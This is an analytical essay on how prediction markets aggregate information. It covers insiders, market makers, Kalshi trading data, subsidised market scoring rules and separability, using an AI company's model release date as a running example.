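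A weak point in the paradox is its assumption that informed traders take the price as given, expecting it to be just as informative if they stopped doing research. That is reasonable if thousands of others are studying the same asset, but false for an analyst who is the only person studying the AI company. According to *Revealing information -- or not -- in a social network of traders* (2026), economists responded to the paradox with models of traders who understand their own effect on the price. Such an analyst might buy in small orders. If the price rose steadily from 50 cents to 80 as she bought, she would pay 65 cents on average and expect 15 cents of profit per contract. She would cover the cost of her research if she could buy about 33,333 contracts. Research can therefore be profitable if the price adjusts slowly enough, but this requires the price to be wrong for a while. *ForesightFlow*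 (2026) applies the same reasoning to prediction markets, where it implies that informed traders earn profits in proportion to their advantage and that some mispricing persists.

### Information people already have

Unlike the analyst, the engineer would have her information even if she could never profit from it. Grossman and Stiglitz show that prices can fully reflect information only if it is free. A market price can therefore fully reflect a launch date known to the staff without paradox, though the engineer still needs a reason to act on what she knows.

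Fear of better-informed traders is a problem with both kinds of information. An outsider who offers YES at 50 cents may lose money to an employee or to a diligent analyst, and can't tell which of them is buying. The analyst has the same fear. If she finishes her research 80% confident and finds someone happy to sell her 16,667 contracts at 50 cents, she has to ask whether the seller works at the company. Insiders can therefore discourage outsiders from doing research at all. This matters more for release dates than for a question such as whether AI will speed up economic growth in the 2030s, where nobody has inside knowledge and so almost all the useful information has to come from research.

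In laboratory markets, people buy information even when they don't profit from it. Page and Siemroth (2017), in *An experimental analysis of information acquisition in prediction markets*, found that traders bought so much information that the informed ones lost money on average after paying for it. They didn't learn to stop, and prices were closer to true values when traders had bought more information. *Information (Non)Aggregation in Markets with Costly Signal Acquisition* also reports that informed traders traded better but failed to recover their costs, but in that experiment markets failed to aggregate costly information. These results suggest that overconfident or curious traders may make prices somewhat more accurate by buying information at a loss, but it would be risky to count on them to buy research that costs $5,000.

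A sponsor could pay traders instead. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) models a market that pays traders for improving on the previous forecast and lets them buy signals before each trade. If signals are cheap enough, the price always converges to the true value of any contract that pays a different amount in every state of the world. But an event contract typically pays $1 in many states and nothing in many others. The paper's classification of contracts implies that traders can all agree on a wrong price for such a contract, with none of them finding it worthwhile to buy a signal to check the price, even when signals cost almost nothing.

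### Does the theorem refute itself?

The economist David Glasner (2021), in *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument*, thinks Milgrom and Stokey drew the wrong lesson from their theorem. The theorem implies that private information is never valuable and that nobody makes money by trading on it, which he considers obviously false. He would have found the argument profound if they had presented it as a *reductio ad absurdum* of rational expectations.

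But a false conclusion shows only that at least one assumption is false. The theorem also assumes that traders have no unmet need for insurance and that they agree on how to read evidence, and either assumption could be false. Neeman showed that even slight doubts about other traders' rationality can restore trade. Glasner is right that the assumptions can't all hold in real markets, but the theorem doesn't establish that the assumption of rational expectations is the false one.

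Glasner's criticism of how the theory treats prices seems stronger. He argues that rational expectations are a property of an equilibrium and not of the people in it, much as having angles that sum to 180 degrees is a property of a triangle and not of any one angle. People who reason well may still expect different prices if they know different things. Theorem 2 shows that traders would be content with a price of 94 cents if they reached it, but rationality doesn't guarantee that they would reach it.

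Glasner also objects that traders can't infer the cause of a price change from the change alone. In Milgrom and Stokey's model they can, because only information arrives between the two rounds. On a real exchange, YES might rise from 60 cents to 65 because an employee has learned something, or because a start-up owner has bought insurance against the release. Traders who can't tell which happened will raise their estimates only part of the way, and the employee can keep buying at a price that doesn't yet reflect what she knows.

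## Who takes the losing side in real markets?

An employee can keep buying YES at 65 cents only if other people keep selling it to her. The conditions of Milgrom and Stokey's theorem rule out such sellers, so at least one of those conditions must fail. The theorem assumes that traders start from a Pareto-optimal position. That isn't true of a start-up owner who wants insurance against the release, or of two people who have always disagreed about the release and haven't yet bet on it. The theorem also assumes that traders are risk-averse, which someone who bets for excitement is not. Finally, it assumes that traders can take each other's rationality for granted. They can't if one of them overrates her own judgement and doesn't ask why a stranger wants to bet against her.

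### A market maker who can't tell her customers apart

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, modelled a market maker who offers to buy or sell one unit to each customer who arrives. She has no costs, and competition keeps her expected profit at zero. Some customers have private information. Others are liquidity traders, who trade for personal reasons such as a promotion or the loss of a job. She loses money to the informed customers and can't recognise them, so she has to recover it from the liquidity traders through the spread.

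Suppose an event contract covers a release that is 50% likely, and a share m of customers know whether it is coming. They buy YES if it is and sell YES if it isn't. The other customers don't know and are equally likely to buy or sell.

If the release is coming, the next customer buys with probability m + (1 − m)/2, or (1 + m)/2. If it isn't, only uninformed customers buy, so the probability is (1 − m)/2. These two numbers add up to 1, and the outcomes were equally likely at the start, so a purchase raises the probability of a release to (1 + m)/2. The market maker breaks even by asking that price. By the same reasoning she bids (1 − m)/2, so the spread is m.

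| Share of customers who know | Bid for YES | Ask for YES | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.00 |
| 6% | $0.47 | $0.53 | $0.06 |
| 20% | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.20 |
| 50% | $0.25 | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| 100% | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

When 20% of customers know the answer, 20 of every 100 buyers gain 40 cents each and the other 80 lose an average of 10 cents each. The uninformed buyers therefore lose $8 in total to the informed ones, and the market maker breaks even.

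In this illustration the market closes only when everyone is informed, because the uninformed customers trade at any price. Real uninformed customers are more careful. Suppose they will accept an expected loss of at most 10 cents to trade. Once more than 20% of customers know the answer, the ask rises above 60 cents and the uninformed buyers leave. Everyone who still wants to buy knows that the release is coming, so the market maker has to ask $1. Glosten and Milgrom point out that a market that breaks down this way stays shut until the insiders leave or their news gets out some other way, because without trades nobody learns anything from them.

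While the market is open, the price gradually comes to reflect what the insiders know. If 20% of traders are informed, each purchase multiplies the market maker's odds of a release by 1.5, and each sale divides them by 1.5. If the release is coming, about 60% of orders are purchases, so a typical run of 25 orders has 15 purchases and 10 sales, which raises the price from 50 cents to about 88. Glosten and Milgrom prove more generally that the market maker's estimate and the insiders' estimates tend to converge.

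The model avoids the no-trade theorem because customers differ in how much they want the asset for reasons unrelated to its value. Without these differences, the market maker would set a spread wide enough to stop all trade.

### How an insider hides

The engineer might want thousands of contracts, so she has to consider how her own orders affect the price. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) studied this problem with a single insider who knows exactly what an asset will be worth and noise traders who buy and sell random amounts. Market makers see only the total of the orders in each round, and they set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that total. A rush of buying could come from either the insider or the noise traders, so the market makers raise the price less than they would if they knew it came from the insider.

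The insider trades less than she would if her orders didn't move the price. If there is only one round of trading, half of her information ends up in the price, meaning that the variance of the asset's value, as estimated by the market makers, falls by half. If there are many rounds, heavy buying in one would raise the price in the next, so she spreads her orders out. When trading is continuous, her information enters the price at a constant rate, so half of it is in the price midway through the trading period and all of it by the end.

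In Kyle's model, the insider's profit comes from the noise traders. If they trade twice as much, the insider doubles her own orders and her profit, and the price is exactly as informative as before. Grossman and Stiglitz found much the same in their model, where extra noise led to extra research. Kyle's result holds only if the insider is risk-neutral, since a cautious insider wouldn't double her stake.

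The October price of a contract on a December release might therefore reflect only part of what the engineer knows, even if she has been trading for weeks. But if ten colleagues have the same information, each has a reason to buy before the others do, and the price should move sooner. She would also hurry if she feared the company might announce its plans at any moment.

### People who simply disagree

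Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*, modelled a market in which nobody needs insurance and people trade because their priors differ. Each trader has a limited budget, like the $500 cap on the Iowa exchange, and stakes all of it on whichever side she thinks is underpriced. The price moves less than the evidence warrants, even though the traders agree on how strong each piece of evidence is and the price reveals their private evidence.

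Suppose traders' prior probabilities that a release is coming are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Without evidence, the market opens at 50 cents, with half the money on each side. Now suppose that before it opens, everyone learns something four times as likely if a release is coming as if it isn't. A trader who began at 50% now puts the probability at 80%, so one might expect the market to open at 80 cents.

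At 80 cents, everyone whose prior was above 50% would buy YES and everyone else would buy NO. For each dollar in the market, the optimists' 50 cents would buy 0.625 YES contracts, and the pessimists' 50 cents would buy 2.5 NO contracts at 20 cents each. Every YES contract must be matched with a NO contract, so the price of YES has to fall until enough pessimists switch to buying it. The numbers of contracts match at 67 cents, with two thirds of the money on YES and one third on NO. The trader who is indifferent at that price had a prior of 33%.

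Ottaviani and Sørensen's equation gives the same result. When traders' priors are evenly spread, the odds implied by the price are the square root of the strength of the evidence, so evidence of 4 to 1 gives odds of 2 to 1. The shortfall is smaller when priors are closer together. It can disappear if the exchange limits the number of contracts each trader may buy instead of the money she may stake, because optimists can then buy as many contracts at a high price as at a low one.

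If the evidence arrives after the traders have placed their bets at 50 cents, Milgrom and Stokey's result applies, and the price can go straight to 80 cents without any trade. The price is too low only if the evidence arrives while people are still placing their first bets. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the price then tends to rise further as more evidence arrives.

Manski assumed the same all-or-nothing betting when he warned against reading a price as an average belief. By his formula, a price of 67 cents is compatible with an average belief anywhere from 44% to 89%. The average in this example is about 72%, only five points above the price. Ottaviani and Sørensen also consider traders with logarithmic utility, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed in their reply to Manski. The price then equals the average belief, 72 cents, but it still understates what the traders have learned. It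 stays below 80 cents because people who start out nearly certain hardly respond to the evidence.

Bürgi and colleagues note a limitation of the reply to Manski, citing a proof by He and Treich (2017) that the price equals the average belief under logarithmic utility but under no other utility function in the same standard family. They also doubt that Kalshi's customers choose their stakes as logarithmic utility implies, because the median transaction in their data was only $35.

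### Hedgers

Hedgers may be willing to lose money on average in order to reduce a risk. Works in Progress gives options and foreign exchange as examples of zero-sum markets in which sophisticated firms trade with one another on a huge scale, largely because one side wants to hedge and the other wants a return. Kalshi used the same argument when it asked the CFTC for permission to list election contracts.

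The magazine replies that banks have usually already built a better product for any risk that many people want to hedge. When the article appeared in May 2024, Kalshi's three most popular markets were all about US interest rates, which traders could already hedge with futures. Bartlett and O'Hara go further and assume that nobody uses a prediction market to rebalance a portfolio. Some customers probably do, but hedgers seem to account for little of the trading, judging by the sums involved.

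If the start-up owner who would lose her customers after the release has $500,000 at stake, she would need 500,000 YES contracts for full cover, which cost $325,000 at 65 cents. In the data that Bürgi and colleagues collected up to April 2025, traders on both sides put a total of $8,982 into the median contract. In one inflation market they describe, a buyer could get only $33.60 worth of YES at the best price and another $3,336 worth at a cent more. The owner's order would have driven the price far above 65 cents.

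The firms that might sell her this insurance have trouble hedging too. Bartlett and O'Hara cite a Bloomberg report that large stock-trading firms stayed away from Kalshi partly because they could not hedge the positions they would be left holding.

### Savers, gamblers and sharps

That leaves people who bet for fun or because they think they know better. Works in Progress divides the people who trade in financial markets into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who hope to profit from superior analysis. Sharps need other traders to profit from, and they can make more in a large market even if their advantage is smaller. A one per cent advantage in a billion-dollar market is worth $10 million, while a ten per cent advantage in a $50 million market is worth $5 million. Savers bring most of the money to the stock market, but they have no reason to put a pension into a contract that loses money on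 average.

Gamblers might take the savers' place, but the article argues that gamblers want quick results and an event that people already follow. In late March 2024, Betfair's customers had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer. They had staked £227,421 on a match under way at a minor tournament in Naples, where no player ranked higher than 87th in the world. Even for the 2020 US presidential election, 42% of the money staked up to the vote arrived in the final week. If neither savers nor gamblers trade on a serious question, the sharps can trade only with one another and have reason to fear every offer, much as in the no-trade theorem. The article concludes that markets on most important questions won't work without subsidies.

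Trading has grown since then. According to Bartlett and O'Hara, Kalshi's customers traded less than $1 million a month in mid-2021 and more than $4.1 billion in February 2026. At first glance, this growth undermines the article *Why prediction markets aren't popular*.

But much of the growth came from the kind of betting that the article expected gamblers to like. Bürgi and colleagues note that volume jumped in January 2025, when Kalshi began to take bets on sport. Its Super Bowl markets alone drew more than $1 billion in early 2026, equal to about a quarter of February's volume. Kalshi's customers also preferred short-term bets before sports betting became large there. About 70% of the contracts that Bürgi and colleagues studied had prices only on the closing day, or on that day and the day before.

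Little of the trading that Bartlett and O'Hara studied concerns questions like an AI release. Of the 258.7 million trades they counted up to March 2026, about 3 million, or just over 1%, were in what they call single-name markets, which depend on one company or person. Another 15% were in markets on economic statistics and asset prices, many of which settle within a day. The remaining 84% were mainly in politics, sport, entertainment and weather, or in combination bets.

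The article underestimated how popular event contracts could become, but its account of what gamblers want has proved largely right. It may have been too pessimistic about contracts on company news that is due soon. Three million trades is a small share of Kalshi's business but still a lot of bets, and many of the people who made them were willing to overpay.

### Who loses on Kalshi

Kalshi's records show which trader posted an offer, the "maker", and which accepted it, the "taker". Bürgi and colleagues used these records to study 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events from 2021 to April 2025. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading and markets open for less than a day. After fees, the average return was −9.64% for makers and −31.46% for takers.

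Both averages are negative, even though one side's loss is the other side's gain before fees, because the study gives every purchase equal weight regardless of its price. In the earlier example of a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time, the buyer loses 40% on average, while the person who pays 95 cents for the matching NO gains about 2%. The two percentages average −19%, although the average loss and the average gain are both 2 cents. Two thirds of the prices in the data were at most 10 cents or at least 90, so this effect is large, and takers as a group didn't lose 31% of all the money they staked.

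Takers bought 56.5% of the contracts that cost 10 cents or less, which had the worst returns, and only takers paid fees in this period. Makers got better prices because they were willing to wait. They earned an average of 2.6% on contracts that cost at least 50 cents, but the standard deviation was 33%, so a few bad bets could easily wipe out the gain.

Bürgi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people disagree and also exaggerate small chances. In the version that fits the data, traders on average treat a 5% chance as about 9%. People with strong views accept offers at once, while those with milder views, the makers, post offers and wait. If traders only disagreed, the model would have makers earning their best returns on cheap contracts, but makers lost money on them.

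Ottaviani and Sørensen explained the same favourite–longshot bias without assuming that traders make errors of judgement: limited budgets keep down the price of a likely winner. Bürgi and colleagues can't test that explanation, because everyone in their model buys a contract of the same size, which removes the effect of budgets. They have good evidence that cheap contracts are bad bets, but less evidence that misjudged probabilities are the cause.

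Bartlett and O'Hara tried to separate losses to informed traders from losses due to optimism, which the evidence above does not do. They found that effective half-spreads on Kalshi averaged about three cents. In the simple model above, that spread covers a market maker's losses only if no more than 6% of customers trading at 50 cents know the answer. Yet before fees, makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets, where insiders are most likely, compared with 0.82 cents in markets on economic statistics and asset prices.

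The difference came from customers who liked to bet that something would happen. In single-name markets, takers bought YES in about 60% of trades, but only about 31% of those markets settled at YES. Makers came out ahead because they won 63% of the time, even though they lost more on a losing contract (23 cents) than they gained on a winning one (16 cents).

A market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl shows who lost money and who gained it. Bartlett and O'Hara cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event and that members of the fraternity bet on NO. Bezos didn't attend. Customers who had bought YES lost almost $100,000. About $70,000 of that went to customers who had bought NO, presumably not all of whom had the tip, and the market makers kept $29,274. The market makers profited despite trading against well-informed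 people because enough other customers were wrong.

Makers can take the losing side. In one market, traders bet on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on its earnings call in January 2026. An executive said "Warner Brothers", and the price of YES rose sharply. Traders who had read the rules knew, without any inside information, that only the exact phrase counted, and they bought NO for the next 40 minutes. Makers lost $75,754 over the life of the market.

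### Price the bet as if someone has accepted it

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the market maker sets her ask at the value she would give the asset after learning that the next customer wanted to buy. An outsider who posts an offer should do the same. Suppose the outsider thinks a release is 60% likely and offers YES at 65 cents. She makes an average of 5 cents from a buyer who knows nothing, but loses 35 cents to an employee who knows the release is coming. She breaks even if one buyer in eight is such an employee. If she expects a larger share, she should raise her price or withdraw the offer.

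An offer left open is riskier, because the news may change while she is away. Suppose there is a 10% chance this week of a leak that confirms the release, and that someone will certainly take her 65-cent offer if it happens. Without a leak, there is a 30% chance that an ordinary buyer takes it. She still thinks a release is 60% likely overall. But if she returns to find that someone has bought from her, there is a 27% chance that the leak has happened, and the probability of a release is about 68%. She expected to make 5 cents on the sale, but on average she loses almost 3. Bürgi and colleagues note that makers must be ready to cancel orders when new evidence emerges.

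Someone who accepts an offer to sell should be just as cautious, and ask what kind of person would want to sell at that price and why nobody else has already bought.

The rule still allows betting. In most of Kalshi's single-name markets, a buyer of YES was more likely to be an optimist than an insider, and people who sold to these buyers usually profited. The danger of trading against an insider is greatest when an obscure contract suddenly attracts a buyer. Few gamblers care whether a company will release a minor model by Friday, so someone who wants 1,000 contracts on it may well work at the company.

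## Can a subsidised market get experts to reveal what they know?

An employee who knows the answer to an obscure question may find nobody to bet against. A sponsor who wants the answer can solve this by offering bets it expects to lose.

A subsidy removes a premise of the no-trade theorem. In Tirole's proof, the traders' gains add up to zero, so nobody can expect a profit unless somebody else expects a loss. If a sponsor puts in $500 and expects to lose it, the traders' gains add up to $500, and all of them can expect to profit. Chen and Pennock (2007), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, make this point about programs that act as market makers. Without such a program, few people come to a market because few others are there, and a trader who posts an order reveals information with little chance of gaining anything. The program lets even a lone trader put what she knows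 into the price. Chen and Pennock regard its losses as the cost of a more accurate forecast.

A human market maker who kept losing to the engineer would widen her spread or leave, as in Glosten and Milgrom's model. The program keeps trading, so the sponsor needs to know the maximum possible loss in advance.

### Paying for improvement

Hanson's market scoring rule limits the sponsor's loss. It turns a proper scoring rule, which pays a single forecaster for accuracy, into a market. The sponsor posts an opening forecast, and anyone may replace the current forecast with her own. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of her forecast and pays the score of the one she replaced, so she gains if she improved the forecast and loses if she made it worse.

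The logarithmic version works as follows. If a trader changes the probability of the outcome that actually occurs from p to r, she receives

b × ln(r / p)

dollars. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and b is an amount that the sponsor chooses to set the size of the stakes.

Suppose b is $1,000, the question is whether an AI company will release its model by 31 December, and the sponsor opens at 50%. A trader who believes the release is 90% likely moves the forecast to 90%. If the company releases the model, she gains 1,000 × ln(0.9/0.5), or $588. If it doesn't, she has cut the probability of the actual outcome from 50% to 10%, and she loses $1,609. On average she expects to gain

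0.9 × $588 − 0.1 × $1,609 = $368.

She would expect only $347 if she exaggerated and moved the forecast to 95%, and $331 if she stopped at 80%.

Now the engineer arrives. She knows that the release has slipped to February, and she moves the forecast from 90% to 1%.

| | Company releases the model in time | Company does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trader who moved 50% to 90% | +$588 | −$1,609 |
| Engineer who moved 90% to 1% | −$4,500 | +$2,293 |
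| Sponsor | +$3,912 | −$683 |

Most of the engineer's $2,293 comes from the first trader, and the sponsor pays the rest. The sponsor's bill depends only on the opening and final forecasts, because each trader in between receives a score that the next one pays. The bill is largest, at 1,000 × ln 2 or $693, when the final forecast gives the true outcome a probability of 100%. With n outcomes that the sponsor initially treats as equally likely, the maximum loss is b × ln n. The sponsor makes money if the final forecast gives the true outcome a lower probability than the opening one did.

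The opening forecast matters too. A sponsor who opens at 10% can lose up to $2,303 if the release goes ahead. But if everyone already thinks a release is 90% likely, a sponsor who opens at 50% wastes money, because the first person to correct the forecast expects to earn $368 without revealing anything new.

### The same rule as a market in contracts

Traders don't have to think about logarithms. The program can sell YES and NO contracts that pay $1 each, and raise the price of whichever contract people buy. Chen and Pennock show that this amounts to the same thing if the program keeps track of a cost function:

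C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(z/b))

Here y is the number of YES contracts that traders hold, and z is the number of NO contracts. A buyer pays the difference between C after her purchase and C before it. The price of a very small amount of YES is the rate at which C rises with y:

price of YES = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(z/b))

At the start, y and z are zero and YES costs 50 cents. To move the price to 90 cents, the first trader buys 2,197 YES contracts. She pays 1,000 × ln 10 − 1,000 × ln 2, which is $1,609, or about 73 cents per contract. If the company releases the model, she collects $2,197, so her profit is again $588.

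Each trade goes through at once, so nobody has to leave an offer open for an insider to exploit, as the outsider did earlier when she offered YES at 65 cents. A trader's profit or loss depends only on the forecast she replaced, her own forecast and the outcome. She still has to consider whether the person who set the current price knew more than she does.

### How large a subsidy?

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random variation in supply lets research pay for itself, and a subsidy can do the same. But when b is $1,000, the analyst would expect to earn only $193 from $5,000 of research that would leave her either 80% or 20% confident of a release. To cover her costs, the sponsor would have to set b at about $26,000 and risk losing about $18,000.

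A better formula can't avoid this trade-off. Chen and Pennock compared how far the price moves when someone buys a contract from programs with the same maximum loss. They proved that no program can beat another at every price. The logarithmic rule lets people trade more near 50 cents without moving the price much, while another formula does better near $0 and $1.

### When the price ends up right

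A subsidy gives each trader a reason to trade, but the price might still fail to combine what they know. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, worked out when the price does combine it. In his model, traders have a common prior and care only about their average winnings. Each has some information, and together they have enough to determine what the contract will pay. They take turns revising the forecast under a market scoring rule, over infinitely many rounds that get ever shorter before trading closes.

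The answer depends on whether the contract is separable. A contract is separable unless there is a prior under which its value is uncertain but all traders would expect the same value, whatever each had observed. Ostrovsky proved that in every equilibrium, the price of a separable contract converges to the value implied by the traders' pooled information. For any non-separable contract, there is a prior and an equilibrium in which the price does not converge to that value.

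The proof for a market scoring rule imagines an observer who has no private information but sees every forecast and knows the traders' strategies.

1. The observer revises her beliefs after each forecast, but she can never predict which way the next revision will go. If she could, she would have made it already. Probabilities that behave like this must eventually settle down.
2. Suppose they settle while she is still unsure what the contract will pay. Since the contract is separable, there is some chance that a trader has seen something that makes her expected value differ from the price.
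3. That trader could profit by revising the forecast, and the profit available to her doesn't shrink to nothing as the rounds go by. But she can't be taking it, because her revision would change the observer's beliefs. She is therefore passing up a profit, which can't happen in equilibrium.
4. So the observer ends up certain of the contract's value, and since her beliefs are right on average, her certainty is justified. If the price were still different, even she could profit by correcting it.

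Ostrovsky also proved the result for a version of Kyle's market, where the profits come from noise traders instead of a sponsor. In both versions, traders must be able to work out what everyone else's trades reveal, which the AI agents in Galanis's experiment often couldn't do.

### Two coins

The earlier contract on whether two clues match is non-separable. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and the results are the clues. Whichever side each sees, the chance of a match is 50%, so neither has a reason to move the price from 50 cents, even though their two results together determine whether the contract is worth $0 or $1.

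Taking more turns doesn't help. Ann would forecast 50% whichever side her coin showed, so Bob learns nothing from her forecast, and she learns nothing from his. The sponsor pays nothing and gets no information.

Ostrovsky, who uses an equivalent example, gives a test for separability. It assigns each trader a number for each thing she might observe. The traders' numbers must add up to more than zero whenever the contract is worth more than a given price, and to less than zero whenever it is worth less. The contract is separable if such an assignment exists for every possible price. For the coins at 50 cents, Ann's and Bob's numbers for heads must have a positive sum, and so must their numbers for tails, so all four numbers have a positive total. But the sums for heads–tails and tails–heads must both be negative, which would make the same total negative. No such assignment exists, so the contract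 is not separable.

### What this means for real questions

A yes/no question can depend on several facts and still be separable. Suppose the company will release its model only if training succeeds and the safety team approves, and a different employee knows each fact. Either employee can push the price towards zero if she has bad news, and the contract is separable. A contract that requires at least two approvals out of three is also separable.

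The wording of a question can determine whether a market gets experts to reveal what they know. Suppose one employee knows the month in which company A will release its model, and another knows the month for company B. "Will A release before B?" is separable, because an earlier date for A can only raise the chance of YES and an earlier date for B can only lower it. "Will A and B release in the same month?" has the same structure as the coin example. Learning that A will release in June makes a match more likely if B is also planning for June, and less likely if B isn't.

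The price gets stuck only if the probabilities balance. If one month is a more likely release date than the others, each employee can learn something about the chance of a match from her own information, and the others can learn something from her trade. Ostrovsky notes that under almost any prior, a market scoring rule combines all the information even for a non-separable contract, as long as the traders don't randomise their trades, but nobody had settled what happens if they do.

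A sponsor can also list more contracts. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) extends Ostrovsky's theorem to markets with several contracts, and shows that traders who think only about their current trade also reach the right prices if the contracts are separable. In the coin example, the sponsor could list one contract for each of the four combinations. A contract that pays in exactly one combination is always separable, and Ann can rule out two of the four as soon as she sees her coin. The maximum loss doubles to $1,386. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Two companies and twelve months give 144 combinations and a maximum loss of almost $5,000. Chen and Pennock also warn that such markets divide traders' attention among too many outcomes.

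### Waiting and bluffing

Ostrovsky's theorem is about the price at the end of trading. Until then, a trader who can trade more than once may prefer to hide what she knows.

Sometimes an expert has no reason to hide what she knows. Suppose Ann and Bob each have evidence about the release that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. With b at $1,000 and an opening price of 50 cents, whoever trades first expects to earn $193. The other expects only $126, because the first trade has already moved the price part of the way. Ostrovsky reports that Yiling Chen and five co-authors proved in 2007 that honest trading at every turn is an equilibrium in cases like this, where the traders' signals are independent given the outcome. Their proof covers the logarithmic rule with a fixed number of turns.

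The incentives reverse if Ann and Bob have coins that each land heads 60% of the time. The coins have a 52% chance of matching, so the sponsor opens the price at 52 cents. If Ann trades first and honestly, she moves the price to 60 cents after heads or 40 cents after tails, and earns $19 on average. Bob can infer her coin from her trade, so he knows whether the coins match and earns $673 on average.

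Suppose they trade in the order Ann, Bob, Ann. Ann does nothing on her first turn. Bob trades honestly, because he has only one turn and so has nothing to gain by hiding his information. Ann then collects the $673.

She might do even better by bluffing. If she has seen heads, she could move the price to 40 cents as though she had seen tails, at an expected loss of $68. If Bob believes her, he becomes certain of the wrong answer and might push the price to within a cent of it. Ann then moves the price to within a cent of the right answer and gains $4,595. A rational Bob wouldn't trust her first trade, so an early price may reflect little of what either of them knows.

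Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, explain the difference between these cases. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. For predicting rain, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. The temperature and the dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together. Chen and Waggoner proved that traders reveal their information as soon as possible in every equilibrium if it meets a strong definition of substitutes, and delay as long as possible if it meets a strong definition of complements.

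Ostrovsky reports a related problem that Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami found in 2008. When traders' signals are independent of one another and together determine the contract's value, honest trading is almost never an equilibrium, and no equilibrium guarantees that the price will reflect all their information after a finite number of trades. So two analysts studying the same public evidence have reason to trade quickly, while employees who each know one part of a launch plan may wait for the others to trade. A price two months before the deadline could then be much less informative than the final one, even if Ostrovsky's theorem applies.

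Dimitrov and Sami's remedy is to pay less for later revisions. Ostrovsky proved that the price of a separable contract still converges under this rule, and noted that traders become almost honest if the payments shrink fast enough. Chen and Waggoner looked for a scoring rule that would turn any given set of signals into substitutes, but found that in general there isn't one.

### Traders who don't know the odds

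The traders in Ostrovsky's model can put an exact probability on everything. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2024), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, consider traders who have only a range of probabilities and judge each trade by the least favourable one, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion. Such a trader is certain to break even by leaving the price alone, so she changes it only if it lies outside her range.

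Their example is a contract that pays $1 if Britain votes for Brexit. The other possible outcomes are a vote to remain and a cancelled referendum. Ann knows only whether the referendum is going ahead. Bob knows only whether the result is a vote to remain. In fact, Britain votes for Brexit. The sponsor has opened the market at a price of zero.

If Ann had exact probabilities, she would raise the price somewhat. Bob would infer that the referendum was going ahead, and since he could already rule out a vote to remain, he would move the price to $1. If instead Ann learns that the referendum is going ahead and thinks the chance of Brexit is anywhere from zero to one half, she leaves the price at zero. She would have done the same if she knew there was no referendum, so Bob learns nothing from her. If his range also starts at zero, he leaves the price alone too, and it stays at zero even though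 together they know it should be $1.

This contract pays in only one of the three outcomes, so it is separable, and Ostrovsky's theorem would apply if the traders had exact probabilities. The failure persists even if their initial range runs from zero to a tiny positive number, but it depends on the opening price. With an opening price of 30 cents, Ann would have left the price there if the referendum was going ahead and moved it to zero if it wasn't. Bob could then have worked out what she knew.

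To avoid the problem, a contract has to be strongly separable. This means that at any wrong price, and whatever information is already public, there must be a trader who could have seen something that makes her certain the price is too high or too low. The 2019 version of the paper suggests a contract that pays $3 for Brexit, $2 for a vote to remain and $1 for a cancelled referendum. Ann's forecast is then at least $2 if the referendum is going ahead and exactly $1 if it isn't, so Bob can always tell which is true. However, with three or more possible outcomes, no contract is strongly separable for every way information might be spread among the traders. A sponsor who doesn't know who has which information therefore can't be sure of choosing a contract that works.

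Galanis and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory, where participants took turns forecasting a contract's value and earned money according to a market scoring rule. The experiment varied the opening price, whether participants had precise or imprecise probabilities, and whether the contract was strongly separable or merely separable. When the contract was merely separable, the forecasts combined information significantly worse under imprecise probabilities, and the opening price influenced the result. Neither factor made a significant difference when the contract was strongly separable.

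The experiment is good evidence that vague odds can keep a price from moving, but it is harder to know how often this happens in real markets. Galanis and colleagues point out that one market on the actual referendum closed with a 15% chance of Brexit, while an average of polls put the two sides only two points apart. But events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, and traders may have had little private information for the price to combine.

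### Buying information during trading

Ostrovsky left open what happens when traders have to pay for their information. Galanis and Mikhalishchev found that an event contract can get stuck at a wrong price even if research costs almost nothing, as described earlier. With b at $1,000, a trader who agrees with a price of 50 cents would expect to earn $693 by learning the answer for certain. At 99 cents she would expect $56, and at 99.9 cents only $8. However little the research costs, it won't be worth doing if the price is close enough to $1. But if 99.9% is a sound estimate, the price will be badly wrong only one time in a thousand.

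Their model also shows how one small purchase can release a lot of information. In one example, a contract is worth $0, $1, $2 or $3, and two traders are stuck at a forecast of $1.50. The first buys a weak signal and lowers the forecast to $1.20. The second can infer from this change exactly what the contract will pay, and moves the forecast to $0 without buying a signal. The forecast is now correct, but under a squared penalty the second trader earns more than the first, who paid for the signal.

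As signals become cheaper in this example, the market's accuracy jumps from poor to perfect once a single trader finds a signal worth buying. The average answer in a poll improves only gradually, because respondents can't learn from each other. The market's advantage depends on traders drawing exact conclusions from small price changes, which would be hard for real people.

### Risk, pay and secrecy

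All these models assume that traders don't mind risk. Yet a trader who wants to move the price from 50 cents to 90 must risk $1,609 for the chance to gain $588. If she has $2,000 and the logarithmic utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed, she will stop at about 80 cents. Others can't tell whether she stopped because of her evidence or because she had too little money. The problem may be temporary. Ostrovsky cites a 2010 paper by Krishnamurthy Iyer, Ramesh Johari and Ciamac Moallemi, in which the price does come to reflect risk-averse traders' information if a condition stronger than separability holds.

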